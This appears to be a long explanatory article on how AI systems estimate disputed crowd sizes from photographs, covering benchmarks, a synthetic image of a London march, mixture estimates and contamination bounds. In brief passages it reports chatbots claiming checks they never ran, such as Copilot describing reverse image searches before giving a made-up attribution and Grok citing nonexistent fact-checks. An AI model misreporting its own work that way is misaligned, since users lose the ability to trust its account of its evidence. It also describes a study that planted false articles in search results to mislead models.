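*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem with links by giving models the image itself. In October it reported results on 1,527 images. Evidence supported the situation shown in 377 of them and refuted it in the other 1,150. The models had to give a verdict and explain it. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing would score about 50%.

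| Model and method | Supported images accepted | Refuted images rejected | Balanced accuracy | Sufficient evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, image only | 80% | 72% | 76% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5, with search and image tools | 84% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, image only | 72% | 80% | 76% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with tools | 84% | 79% | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, image only | 70% | 75% | 72% | 7% |
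| Gemini 3.1 Pro, image only | 29% | 97% | 63% | 6% |

Tools improved GPT-5.5's verdicts by about two percentage points but greatly increased the share of answers with sufficient evidence, so a correct verdict is poor evidence that a model checked anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 71% of the supported images, so its mistakes in Full Fact's trial do not mean that it generally accepts claims too readily.

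Like a detector's flag, a rejection is less likely to be correct when false pictures are rare. If one picture in ten were false, only 28% of the pictures that GPT-5.5 rejected from the image alone would be false, and 33% of those it rejected when using tools.

This benchmark covers many subjects besides crowds and does not include the strongest models of late 2026. It also classifies an AI-generated image as supported if the situation it depicts occurred. That makes sense for checking events, but an AI-generated picture of a real rally could be classified as supported while showing an invented number of people.

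Chatbots did better in a test by NPR and NewsGuard. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and outperformed search engines. The test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the false premise. Questions like this test knowledge of a story more than the ability to date a picture, so the result does not contradict the other results.

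### Reporting what the system checked

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute propose that chatbots display a warning while a major incident is unfolding. That would have been appropriate in both London and Boston, but the same warning would appear above right and wrong answers, so users also need to know how the system reached each answer.

Such an account should name each source and state what it shows. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. If Grok had had to name the "multiple fact-checks" of the Boston video, users could have discovered that none existed.

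An AI system should also group sources by origin. For Boston, it could have reported that NBC10's live broadcast showed the same stage and tents, and that the 2017 date came from one unapproved note whose links did not support it. It should not have listed Grok's replies, the screenshots and Cruz's post as further sources for 2017.

Chatbots sometimes claim to have run checks that they didn't, so the description of those checks should come from the software's record of its searches and comparisons. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have extracted hidden data from a photograph and run three reverse image searches. It then attributed a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar to "John Smith" in Moscow. The agents that Wang and colleagues built record every search and comparison and cite those records in their final reports. The agents can still misinterpret what a search found,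 but a user or auditor can check the cited record.

If a system cannot open the image, it should say so at the start of its answer and ask for the file. It can still report attendance figures that the police, organisers or journalists have published, as long as it makes clear that none of them comes from the picture.

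## A number read off a synthetic photograph (London, May 2026)

An AI system can competently count the people in an image and still give an attendance figure that is wrong by a factor of five. The post about London's "Unite the Kingdom" march of 16 May 2026 invited this mistake. It compared a police figure of 50,000, which was not a count, with an estimate of 200,000 to 400,000 attributed to Grok for a photograph that did not show the march. The comparison implied that the police had missed most of the crowd.

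### Where the two numbers came from

Malashenko found that the picture had already gone viral on 27 February and again on 23 April. A search result also led to a Facebook group promoting two Liberian comedians, with a date of 13 March 2025, but the picture was no longer there. According to Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026), other people presented it as the crowd at a Shakira concert on Copacabana beach on 2 May, but it predates that concert too. The file carried Google's SynthID watermark.

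Neither Malashenko nor Full Fact reproduces a reply from Grok, so the post is the only source for the estimate of 200,000 to 400,000. Grok may have given that range, or the person who posted it may have misquoted Grok or asked a leading question. The range is implausible for a single photograph of a street. Haghani told Full Fact that a million people would fill 40 Westminster Bridges, or 25,000 per bridge, so the picture would have to show enough people to fill 8 to 16 bridges. This does not prove that Grok miscounted the people in the picture, because an image generator can draw a crowd that no real street could hold, but it was a good reason to check where the picture came from.

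The 50,000 was a forecast. Sky News' *London faces 'unprecedented' police operation when rival rallies held* (2026) reported before the march that police expected about 50,000 people to attend, and 30,000 to attend a pro-Palestinian march the same day for Nakba Day, which commemorates the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. Henrys' report for the radio station LBC included arrests up to about 19:30 but still gave 50,000 as the number "set to attend". Someone who read it that evening could easily have mistaken the forecast for a count.

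CP24's *Tens of thousands turn out for U.K. far-right rally, counter demo* (2026), an AFP report with a police update from Saturday evening, states that the force had not yet issued attendance estimates. The next day, Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026) gave an early police estimate of around 60,000, which the force later confirmed to Full Fact. The correct police figure was 20% higher than the one in the post.

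### The dispute over the September 2025 march

The previous march, on 13 September 2025, produced a much larger dispute. Full Fact's *Did police estimate three million people attended the 'Unite the Kingdom' march?* reports that its organiser, Tommy Robinson, wrote on X that he was "hearing police estimate 3 million patriots on the streets". The police had made no such estimate. LADbible quotes an early police figure of around 110,000, and the Metropolitan Police's *26 officers injured in disorder at central London protest* gave 110,000 to 150,000 that evening. In reply to a freedom of information request, the force said the estimate came from CCTV, officers on the ground, police aircraft and partners' assessments, but gave no areas, densities or margin of error.

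Three million people could not have fit in the space, and Haghani thought the police figure was too high as well. He divided the ground visible in Robinson's own footage into four areas, assigned them densities of 1.5 to 3 people per square metre, and estimated a crowd of 60,000 to 90,000. As a check, he tried to count everyone in a section of Stamford Street measuring 12 metres by 15. Full Fact reports that he found 200 people, or 1.1 per square metre, below the 1.5 he had assumed.

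Haghani and the police may have covered different areas. The police described crowds backing up onto Westminster Bridge and people turning off along Victoria Embankment and into side streets. The footage may not have shown all of them, and people also came and went. The evidence supports a wide range for September, from about 60,000 to 150,000, but three million is 20 times the upper end.

### Averaging over two possibilities

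Suppose an AI system receives the May photograph before anyone has traced its origin. Let *p* be the probability that it shows this march. If it does, take 300,000, the middle of the range in the post. If it does not, the picture provides no count of the march and the system has to fall back on other evidence. The post's figure of 50,000 can stand in for that evidence here. A mixture estimate weights each answer by its probability:

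estimate = *p* × 300,000 + (1 − *p*) × 50,000.

The system needs only one probability, that the image is a real photograph of the crowd in question, because it has to rely on the same other evidence whether the image is synthetic or shows a different crowd. Both kinds of error occurred that week. Full Fact's *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend's march* (2026) describes genuine September footage of people crossing Westminster Bridge, which was not on the May route.

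The next table adds 90% intervals, which depend on two assumptions. The first is that 200,000 to 400,000 is a 90% interval with bell-curve errors, which gives a standard error of about 61,000. The second is that the fallback figure has a standard error of 15%, or 7,500.

| Probability that the photograph shows the march | Mixture mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 175,000 | 40,000–378,000 |
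| 0.2 | 100,000 | 38,000–341,000 |
| 0.02 | 55,000 | 38,000–64,000 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 38,000–62,000 |

At *p* = 0.5 the mean is 175,000, but the crowd was probably much larger than that if the picture is genuine, and it was much smaller if the picture isn't. On these assumptions, the chance that the true number was between 100,000 and 200,000 is only about 2.5%.

The variance shows where the uncertainty comes from. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the two answers and *s*₁ and *s*₀ their standard errors, then

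variance = *p* *s*₁² + (1 − *p*) *s*₀² + *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)².

The last term is the variance due to doubt about whether the photograph shows the march. At *p* = 0.5 it makes up 89% of the total variance. The standard error of the mixture is about 132,000, and a perfect count of the heads in the picture would reduce it only to about 125,000. So a system in this position should spend its effort on tracing the photograph.

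Reporting the interval without the mean does not solve the problem. At *p* = 0.5 the interval runs from 40,000 to 378,000 and includes a wide range of crowd sizes that are almost certainly wrong. The upper end is also very sensitive to *p* near 0.05. It is 67,000 at *p* = 0.04 and 241,000 at *p* = 0.06, yet nobody can judge a photograph's origin precisely enough to tell those probabilities apart.

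The mean is useful when planning for many events. A supplier who must order one bottle of water per person for hundreds of uncertain events can add up the means, because the overestimates and underestimates will tend to cancel. But someone who asks about one march wants to know how many people were there. At middling values of *p*, the system should say that about 300,000 people attended if the picture shows this march, and about 50,000 if it does not. When *p* is below 5%, a natural cutoff for a system that gives 90% intervals, the system can leave out the larger answer, though a user with a lot at stake may want to hear about smaller probabilities.

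### Combining measurements that cannot all be right

Astronomers faced a similar problem with the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. In the 1990s, published measurements disagreed by more than their stated errors could explain. The standard way to combine measurements is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance, which gives more weight to precise measurements and so works badly when a precise measurement may be false.

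Suppose the police estimate is 60,000 with a standard error of 10,000, and the count from the photograph is 300,000 with a standard error of 60,000. The weighted average is about 66,000. If the counting software instead reported a standard error of 5,000, the average would rise to 252,000, although the photograph would be no more likely to show the march.

Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, gives each measurement a probability *p* of being right. Instead of one bell curve, each measurement then contributes

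*p* × (curve with the stated error) + (1 − *p*) × (very wide curve).

Multiplying these contributions together and averaging over the possible values of *p* gives the probability of each value of the unknown quantity. If a measurement disagrees with the others, shrinking its stated error eventually reduces its influence, because the calculated probability that the measurement is wrong rises. Press applied the method to 13 measurements of the Hubble constant and obtained a 95% interval of 66 to 82 km/s/Mpc. Most of the measurements had about a 75% chance of being right. When he cut all the stated errors to a third of their size, the resulting probability distribution had three peaks instead of one.

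*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) makes a small change that suits photographs better. If a measurement is wrong, the method returns to what the analyst believed beforehand instead of using a very wide curve. The result is a mixture of every way of sorting the measurements into right and wrong, so two measurements give four possibilities and five photographs would give 32.

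Press also warned that, because the method treats errors as independent, someone could "stuff the ballot box" with repeated measurements that agree but are all wrong. Copies of one synthetic picture would have the same effect, so together they should count as a single measurement.

### The photograph and the other evidence are connected

*p* also depends on evidence beyond the photograph. A crowd of 300,000 people in the street would also appear in other photographs, broadcasters' aerial footage and police estimates.

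Suppose the appearance of the picture leaves *p* at 0.5, and a search then finds no second view of such a crowd. The chance of finding no second view might be 2% if 300,000 people had filled a street in central London, and close to 100% if they had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.02, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.02 and *p* falls to about 2%. The search lowers the mixture mean from 175,000 to 55,000.

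CP24 reports that aerial footage from 16 May showed tens of thousands of people at the rally. For the photograph to be genuine, both this description and the police estimate would have to be badly wrong. An AI system that judges the picture first and uses the other evidence only as a fallback will set *p* too high. An AI system must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it has already lowered *p* because of the lack of other pictures, it should not lower the figure of 300,000 for the same reason.

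### A fake picture does not mean a small crowd

Supporters may share fake images of a march even when the real crowd is large. The London march in September 2025 drew more people than the authorities had expected. That day, thousands of people shared an image of a tree-lined road full of protesters waving Union Jacks, and one post gained 130,000 likes and similar reactions. Full Fact's *Image of crowd waving Union Jacks isn't from recent London protest* concluded that AI had almost certainly generated the image. Euronews (2025) reports that Elon Musk shared another AI image of the march, which showed a building resembling the Arc de Triomphe in Paris in the background.

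The relevant likelihood ratio is

P(a fake spreads | large crowd) / P(a fake spreads | small crowd).

Fakes spread after both London marches, although the police estimate for September was about twice the one for May. Two marches are too few to establish the ratio, but they give no reason to think it is far from 1. Until there is better evidence, a fake should not change the estimate. An AI system that has rejected the photograph should not also lower the police estimate because someone on the organisers' side shared the photograph.

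### How far to trust the police figure

If the photograph is worthless, the estimate depends heavily on the police, whose forecasts were often poor. O'Neill, in *Did 'millions' attend the Unite the Kingdom rally?*, writes that the September crowd of 150,000 was three times what the police had expected, which implies a forecast of about 50,000. He also cites the Nakba Day organisers' reported claim.

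| March | Police forecast | Police estimate afterwards | Organisers' claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unite the Kingdom, September 2025 | About 50,000 | 110,000–150,000 | 3 million |
| Unite the Kingdom, May 2026 | 50,000 | About 60,000 | "Millions" |
| Nakba Day, May 2026 | 30,000 | 15,000–20,000 | 250,000 |

The later estimates ranged from half to three times the forecast. A forecast of 50,000 was therefore compatible with anything from 25,000 to 150,000 people, even before allowing for errors in the estimates.

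The police estimates had a better basis. For May 2026, the police told Full Fact that they had used drone, helicopter and CCTV footage together with estimates of crowd density. But they gave no areas or densities, and did not say whether 60,000 was the peak crowd or the total attendance. The Spectator's O'Neill calls the organisers' figures exaggerations because the police figures are so much lower, but that comparison cannot show how accurate the police figures were.

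The police also had an interest in the number, though its direction is unclear. Three days before the march, in the Metropolitan Police briefing *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*, a senior officer said the day could be one of the busiest for policing in recent years and put the likely cost at £4.5 million. A large crowd would help justify that expense, while a small one might suggest that the movement was fading, which its opponents would welcome. In May the police estimates were far below the organisers' claims for both marches, which had opposing politics, so hostility to one side doesn't explain the gap well. In September the force said attendance had significantly exceeded the organisers' estimates, presumably ones made before the march, since Robinson was claiming millions by then.

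### What the answer should have been

For the London photograph, *p* was zero, because a picture that was online in February cannot show a march in May, whether a camera or an AI tool produced it. A reverse image search could have established this on the day, without a watermark check or a detector. With *p* at zero, the mixture estimate uses only the other evidence and gives the 300,000 figure no weight.

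The right answer about attendance still depended on when the user asked. On the evening of 16 May there was a forecast of 50,000, aerial footage of tens of thousands of people and no police estimate, so "tens of thousands" was as precise as the evidence allowed. From 17 May the best single figure was 60,000, though the police had not stated how uncertain it was.

The September march gives a rough idea of how large that uncertainty was. The midpoint of Haghani's range, 75,000, was 58% of the midpoint of the police range, 130,000. If the police overestimated by as much in May, the true number was about 35,000. The police could also have underestimated. Their first figure in September was 110,000, and the top of their final range was 150,000, which is 36% higher. The same increase in May would give about 80,000. A reasonable estimate is therefore about 60,000, with a plausible range of 35,000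 to 80,000. It would be wrong to call this a 90% interval, because it rests on two discrepancies from one earlier march. The range also assumes that the police figure describes the crowd at its largest, and counting people who left early could raise the total.

Answering only that the picture was fake would also have been a mistake. The user wanted to know about the march, and there was useful evidence about it that did not depend on the picture.

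### Bounds when some photographs may be false

A mixture estimate needs a value for *p*, and often nobody has a good one. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995) shows how much an analyst can learn by assuming only that no more than a certain share of the data is false, without knowing which items are false or how they went wrong. The results are contamination bounds, the lowest and highest values that the true answer could have.

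*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), an earlier version of the paper, works through an example with American household incomes. The Census Bureau's data put 51.5% of households below $30,000 in 1989. But up to 12.1% of households had not answered fully, and the bureau had filled the gaps with its own estimates. If all of those households were recorded below $30,000 but belonged above it, the true share was 51.5 − 12.1 = 39.4%. In the opposite case, it was 51.5 + 12.1 = 63.6%. Without further information about the missing answers, any share between these two is possible.

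The same reasoning works for a crowd if several photographs cover it without overlapping. Let *S* be the sum of the counts, *c*max and *c*min the largest and smallest counts, and *C* the most people that the ground in any one frame could hold. If at most one photograph is false, the true total *N* satisfies

*S* − *c*max ≤ *N* ≤ *S* − *c*min + *C*.

The lower bound assumes that the most crowded picture is fake and that its stretch of street was actually empty, while the upper bound assumes that the emptiest picture is fake and that its stretch was packed.

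In this invented example, five photographs show 7,000, 8,000, 9,000, 12,000 and 14,000 people, for a total of 50,000. Each covers 5,000 square metres, which could hold 20,000 people at four per square metre. If one photograph may be false, the lower bound is 50,000 − 14,000 = 36,000, which assumes that the fullest photograph is false and its area was empty. The upper bound is 50,000 − 7,000 + 20,000 = 63,000, which assumes that the emptiest photograph is false and its area was full. If two or three may be false, the same steps apply to the two or three fullest and emptiest photographs.

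| Most photographs that could be false | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 36,000 | 63,000 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 75,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 86,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 100,000 |

These bounds treat the counts in genuine pictures as exact. If each count had an independent standard error of 10%, allowing for counting error at the 95% level would widen the range for one false picture to about 32,000–67,000.

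An AI system can also use the table to test a claim without settling the total. An organiser's claim that 80,000 people came can be true only if at least three of the five pictures are false. The statement that more than 30,000 came holds if any one picture is false but may not if two are. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) describes this as a breakdown point, the largest share of false data at which a conclusion still holds. The system can then tell a user how many pictures would have to be false for a claim to be true, which may be easier to judge than the probability that any one picture is false.

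The method can't narrow an estimate based on a single photograph of unknown origin, like the one in the London post. If that photograph may be false, the bounds run from zero to the most the frame could hold. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that Horowitz and Manski could put informative bounds on an average only when the probability of contamination was below one.

### Why a forger calls for worst-case bounds

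The analyst can set narrower bounds if an item's chance of being false does not depend on its true value. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated sampling, and they call the case where the assumption does not hold corrupted sampling. In the income example, the assumption narrows the range from 39.4–63.6% to 44.8–58.6%. For the five photographs, the analyst would leave out the false picture and scale up the other four. Leaving out the fullest gives 36,000 × 5/4 = 45,000, and leaving out the emptiest gives 43,000 × 5/4 = 53,750. This range is a third as wide as before, ignoring chance differences between the frames.

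That assumption might hold for a faulty memory card, which damages pictures regardless of what they show, but a forger chooses which picture to fake. Someone who wants a larger total gains most by replacing a picture of a nearly empty street, so whether a picture is false depends on how many people were really there.

Suppose the frame that shows 14,000 people is a forgery, and only 2,000 were standing there. The true total is then 38,000. The worst-case bounds of 36,000 to 63,000 include it, but the narrower range of 45,000 to 53,750 does not. An analyst who allowed only for ordinary counting errors, with an independent standard error of 10% for each frame, would get a 95% interval of about 45,500 to 54,500, which also excludes the true total.

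Average error is misleading here for the same reason. A counting method may be off by 12% on average over test photographs that nobody selected to deceive it. But a forger can look for the picture that moves the total furthest, and can change tactics once people learn to recognise one kind of fake, so past error rates are a poor guide to the error on the next picture. The worst-case bounds do not depend on those rates, and hold for any choice the forger makes within the assumed limit.

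The limit is still an assumption, and a forger can exceed it by faking two pictures instead of one. An analyst should therefore set it by counting independent sources. If one unknown account supplied three of the five photographs, all three could be false, and the range should be 15,000 to 86,000, or slightly narrower depending on which three they are. But a forger who wants people to believe the picture will usually avoid extreme exaggeration, so the truth may rarely lie near the ends of the range.

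### What the width costs

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to answer the user's question. A range of 36,000 to 63,000 does not show whether more than 50,000 people came. The statistician Cochran tried such bounds in 1953 on surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they were often very conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

More data of the same quality does not narrow the bounds. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies them to a medical trial in which some results are contaminated or missing. If 10% of the results are unusable in one group and 6% in the other, the difference in success rates is uncertain by eight percentage points either way, however many patients take part. In *Lee Bounds for Random Objects*, Kurisu, Okamoto and Otsu (2026) calculated a related kind of bound after removing some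 people's answers from a survey of how Americans spend their time. As the share of contamination in their calculation rose from about 6% to 22%, the range for the average share of time spent on leisure widened from 59–64% to 54–68%.

For the five photographs, with at most one false, the width is

*c*max − *c*min + *C* = 14,000 − 7,000 + 20,000 = 27,000.

Most of the range's width comes from the capacity of a single frame, so smaller frames help. If 20 photographs covered the same ground, each would have a capacity of 5,000. With counts between 1,500 and 4,000, one false picture would leave a range only 7,500 wide. But this helps only if the pictures come from different people, because one photographer with four false pictures could make the range as wide as before.

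Verifying some of the photographs also narrows the range. An analyst with time to check only two of the five should usually choose the two fullest. If both prove genuine, the lower bound rises from 36,000 to 41,000, while confirming the two emptiest would lower the upper bound only from 63,000 to 61,000. To lower the upper bound further, the analyst needs a better limit on how many people the ground could have held. If a map showed that trees and parked vehicles left room for only 15,000 people in each frame, the upper bound would fall from 63,000 to 58,000 without checking another photograph.

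## How well AI models count and know their own error

An AI system that estimates the size of a disputed crowd from a photograph needs to count accurately, give a realistic margin of error, and become less confident when the evidence looks false. Researchers tested general-purpose models on all three abilities in 2025 and 2026, but mostly one at a time and rarely with crowds. Most of the tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date.

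### Counting objects and people

*CountQA* (Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 1,500 counting questions about cluttered real scenes. The best model gave the exact number 42.9% of the time, and accuracy fell as the number of objects rose.

A year later, leading models were good at small counts. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,480 questions. In ordinary photographs with up to 20 of the objects to be counted, the best model was exactly right 93% of the time. For dense scenes, the researchers had planned to use crowd photographs from existing collections, but found many ambiguous and hard to verify. Instead, they wrote a program that scattered symbols on 100 blank canvases, so they knew the exact numbers.

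| Model | Exactly right | Within 10% | Average error (symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 82% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 32% | 32.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 29% | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 15% | 32.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 6% | 50.1 |

Deng and colleagues describe errors of 32 to 50 as a third to half of the true count, so a typical canvas held about 100 symbols. If every canvas held that many, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82 good answers account for less than a fifth of its total error, and the other 18 were off by nearly 50 symbols on average. A 10% margin of error would have covered most of its answers but been far too narrow for the rest.

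Models have done worse with real crowds. *CountGD++* (2025) reports that a Gemini 2.5 model was off by 517 people on average on a standard set of dense crowd photographs in which people had marked every head. The model sometimes refused to count, and the researchers treated each refusal as an answer of zero. But refusals can't explain all of the error. The model's root-mean-square error was 1,364, which, with an average error of 517, is possible only if at least one answer was off by 3,600 or more. The largest crowd had 2,256 people, so that answer must have been an overestimate.

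Training can remove much of this error. In *CrowdCue*, Farazi, Ciftler and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,332 hand-labelled photographs showing up to 20,033 people. Before training, it gave a number in the requested format for only 13% of them. After training on 5,010 other photographs, it always did, with an average error of 82 people. P2PNet, the counting network used in São Paulo, had an average error of 84, though its training covered only one of the four collections in the test. The trained model's average error was 70 on the kind of dense photographs where Gemini's was 517. Its errors still grew steeply in crowds of more than 1,000.

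The way a user asks also affects how accurately a model counts. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of counting tests, found that general-purpose models often match specialised ones when the prompt tells them to locate each object before counting. Deng and colleagues found that letting Qwen3.5 models reason step by step raised their accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points. But locating works only for visible people, and *CAPTURe* (2025) found especially high error rates when models had to work out how many objects were hidden behind something else.

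### Intervals that are too narrow

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, ran the most direct test of the intervals AI models give when counting objects in images, though it was small and the models are now old. They put 13 hard counting questions, such as how many birds were in a large flock, to GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The models saw each original picture and 15 blurred, noisy or compressed versions of it, and had to give a best guess and a 95% interval each time.

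In most conditions, the models' intervals contained the true number less than 25% of the time. Their best guesses were often reasonably close, but the models greatly underestimated how far off those guesses might be. They declined to answer only 11 of 624 times, although one question, about bamboo trees with hidden trunks, had no correct answer.

Larger tests without images also found that intervals were too narrow, though by less.

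| Test | Models | Stated probability | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in 13 images | Three models from 2023–2024 | 95% | Mostly below 25% |
| Rough estimation puzzles | Average of several small models | 99% | 65% |
| News forecasts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79% |
| News forecasts | Grok 4 | 90% | 76% |
| News forecasts | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| News forecasts | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 62% |

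*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on puzzles whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The model's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time and its 99% intervals 64%, so asking for more certainty barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer from a model reflects only part of its range of plausible values. If so, a user could ask for an interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends as a 90% interval. They prove that this recovers the model's full range if their theory is right, but that range could still be wrong. Correcting the intervals using questions with known answers, as an analyst can do for a counting network, raised the coverage of the 99% intervals to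 about 99%.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to forecast the answers to 1,000 numerical questions about the news, using a search tool with 320,000 earlier articles. No model's intervals contained the true number as much as 90% of the time. When the true number was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most fell below 65%, and several below 50%. Many disputed crowds are that large, but these percentages may not apply to crowd counts, which can use photographs of the event, unlike forecasts.

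If the errors follow a bell curve, a model with 75% coverage would need intervals about 1.4 times as wide to reach 90%, and a model with 65% coverage would need them about 1.8 times as wide. The prompt can correct part of the shortfall. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval and 68% when the prompt did not mention a probability.

Widening every interval by the same factor works well only if the narrower intervals belong to the more accurate answers. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models to estimate 178 statistics about pay, company funding and health, and to give a full probability distribution for each. The estimates were about as good as an average of five randomly chosen records, and confident estimates were not much more accurate than less confident ones. Qin and Andriushchenko's results are somewhat more encouraging, since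 every model they tested tended to give wider intervals when its estimate was further off.

A model's internal probabilities are not a safe guide to whether its answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an open model that was shown a picture of three baseball players and answered "Four", giving that word a probability of 92%. When the researchers sampled several answers, the model often switched between three and four, which revealed its uncertainty. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that stated confidence was often unreliable too, but less so in models that work with the image while they reason.

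### The interval score

Coverage alone rewards uselessly wide intervals. The interval score, which goes back to a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler, also takes the width into account. For a 90% interval from *L* to *U*, it is

score = (*U* − *L*) + 20 × (distance from the interval to the true value),

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better.

Suppose for illustration that a crowd's true size is 50,000. The range of 200,000 to 400,000 attributed to Grok for the London photograph is 200,000 wide and misses by 150,000, so it scores 200,000 + 20 × 150,000 = 3.2 million. A range of 30,000 to 90,000 contains the true value, so it scores only its width, 60,000.

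| Answer | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–400,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 0–10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| 44,000–46,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 82,000 |
| 30,000–90,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| 40,000–65,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |

The answer 44,000–46,000 is much closer to the truth than most crowd estimates, but it scores worse than 30,000–90,000 because it is too narrow to include the true number. The last two answers both include it, and the narrower one scores better because it is more informative.

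With a factor of 20, a model's best strategy is to report its uncertainty honestly. Raising the upper limit by one person always adds one penalty point for width, and it removes 20 points if the true value lies above the limit. The change is worthwhile if the probability of that is more than 1 in 20, or 5%. The same applies at the lower end. The best interval therefore leaves 5% on each side and covers 90%. For a 95% interval, the factor would be 40.

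A single score depends partly on luck, since the range 44,000–46,000 would have scored 2,000 if the crowd had been 45,000. Averaging scores over many crowds solves that problem, but the largest crowds then dominate the average because their errors involve more people. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore calculate the score from logarithms, so that an error by a factor of two counts the same for any size of crowd. With natural logarithms, the two answers in the worked example score 28.4 and 1.1. This version can't score a range with a lower limit of zero, which would be a reasonable answer if the event may not have happened.

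An interval also can't represent an estimate such as "about 300,000 if the picture is genuine and about 50,000 if it is not". Renda and colleagues used a different rule, the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole stated distribution with the true value. It would give a model credit for assigning a low probability to the numbers in between.

### When the evidence is false or contradictory

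In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Six models had to answer 587 questions by searching and reading. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. The true facts were available in several independent articles, while the false claim usually appeared in only one.

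A single article lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models could search up to 100 times, but they rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained highly confident in wrong answers. Weighing the evidence by likelihood ratio would lead to the opposite result, since several independent articles should outweigh one. These models are now old (GPT-5 was the newest), and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

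A false number can distort a model's count even when the picture is genuine. In one experiment, Farazi and colleagues gave their trained model a crowd photograph and a second image showing P2PNet's count in digits. The model counted more accurately when given P2PNet's real output, but much less accurately when the researchers changed the number.

| Number supplied with the photograph | Average error (people) |
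|---|---|
| P2PNet's count | 63 |
| Zero | 147 |
| Half of P2PNet's count | 167 |
| Random, from 0 to 1,000 | 196 |
| Ten times P2PNet's count | 939 |

Retraining the model with a sentence that allowed it to override the number reduced the error in the last case to 581, still about nine times the error with P2PNet's real count. The model had learned from examples in which the supplied number was usually roughly right, so a model without that training might rely on the number less. But the risk for disputed crowds is clear, because users often send a photograph with somebody's claim about attendance. An AI system can reduce the risk by counting the people before it reads the claim.

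A model that counts well can still miss a false premise in the question. Deng and colleagues asked models how many of some object were in a picture that contained none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model at counting symbols, answered zero only 55% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did so 96% of the time.

Training may also make models' stated confidence more accurate. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained four models to state how likely they were to answer correctly with the evidence they had so far. The training reduced the models' Brier score by up to 60% in medical diagnosis and in questions that require several facts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a wrong answer scores 0.81 if the model gave it 90% confidence and 0.36 if it gave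 it 60%. However, these tests were about insufficient evidence, and a forged photograph can make the evidence seem sufficient.

### How often models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that models can decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

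| Model | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High effort | 4% |

The firm published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. It had published the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. The firm's results page also lists 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, which suggests that the figure can depend on the effort setting as well as the model.

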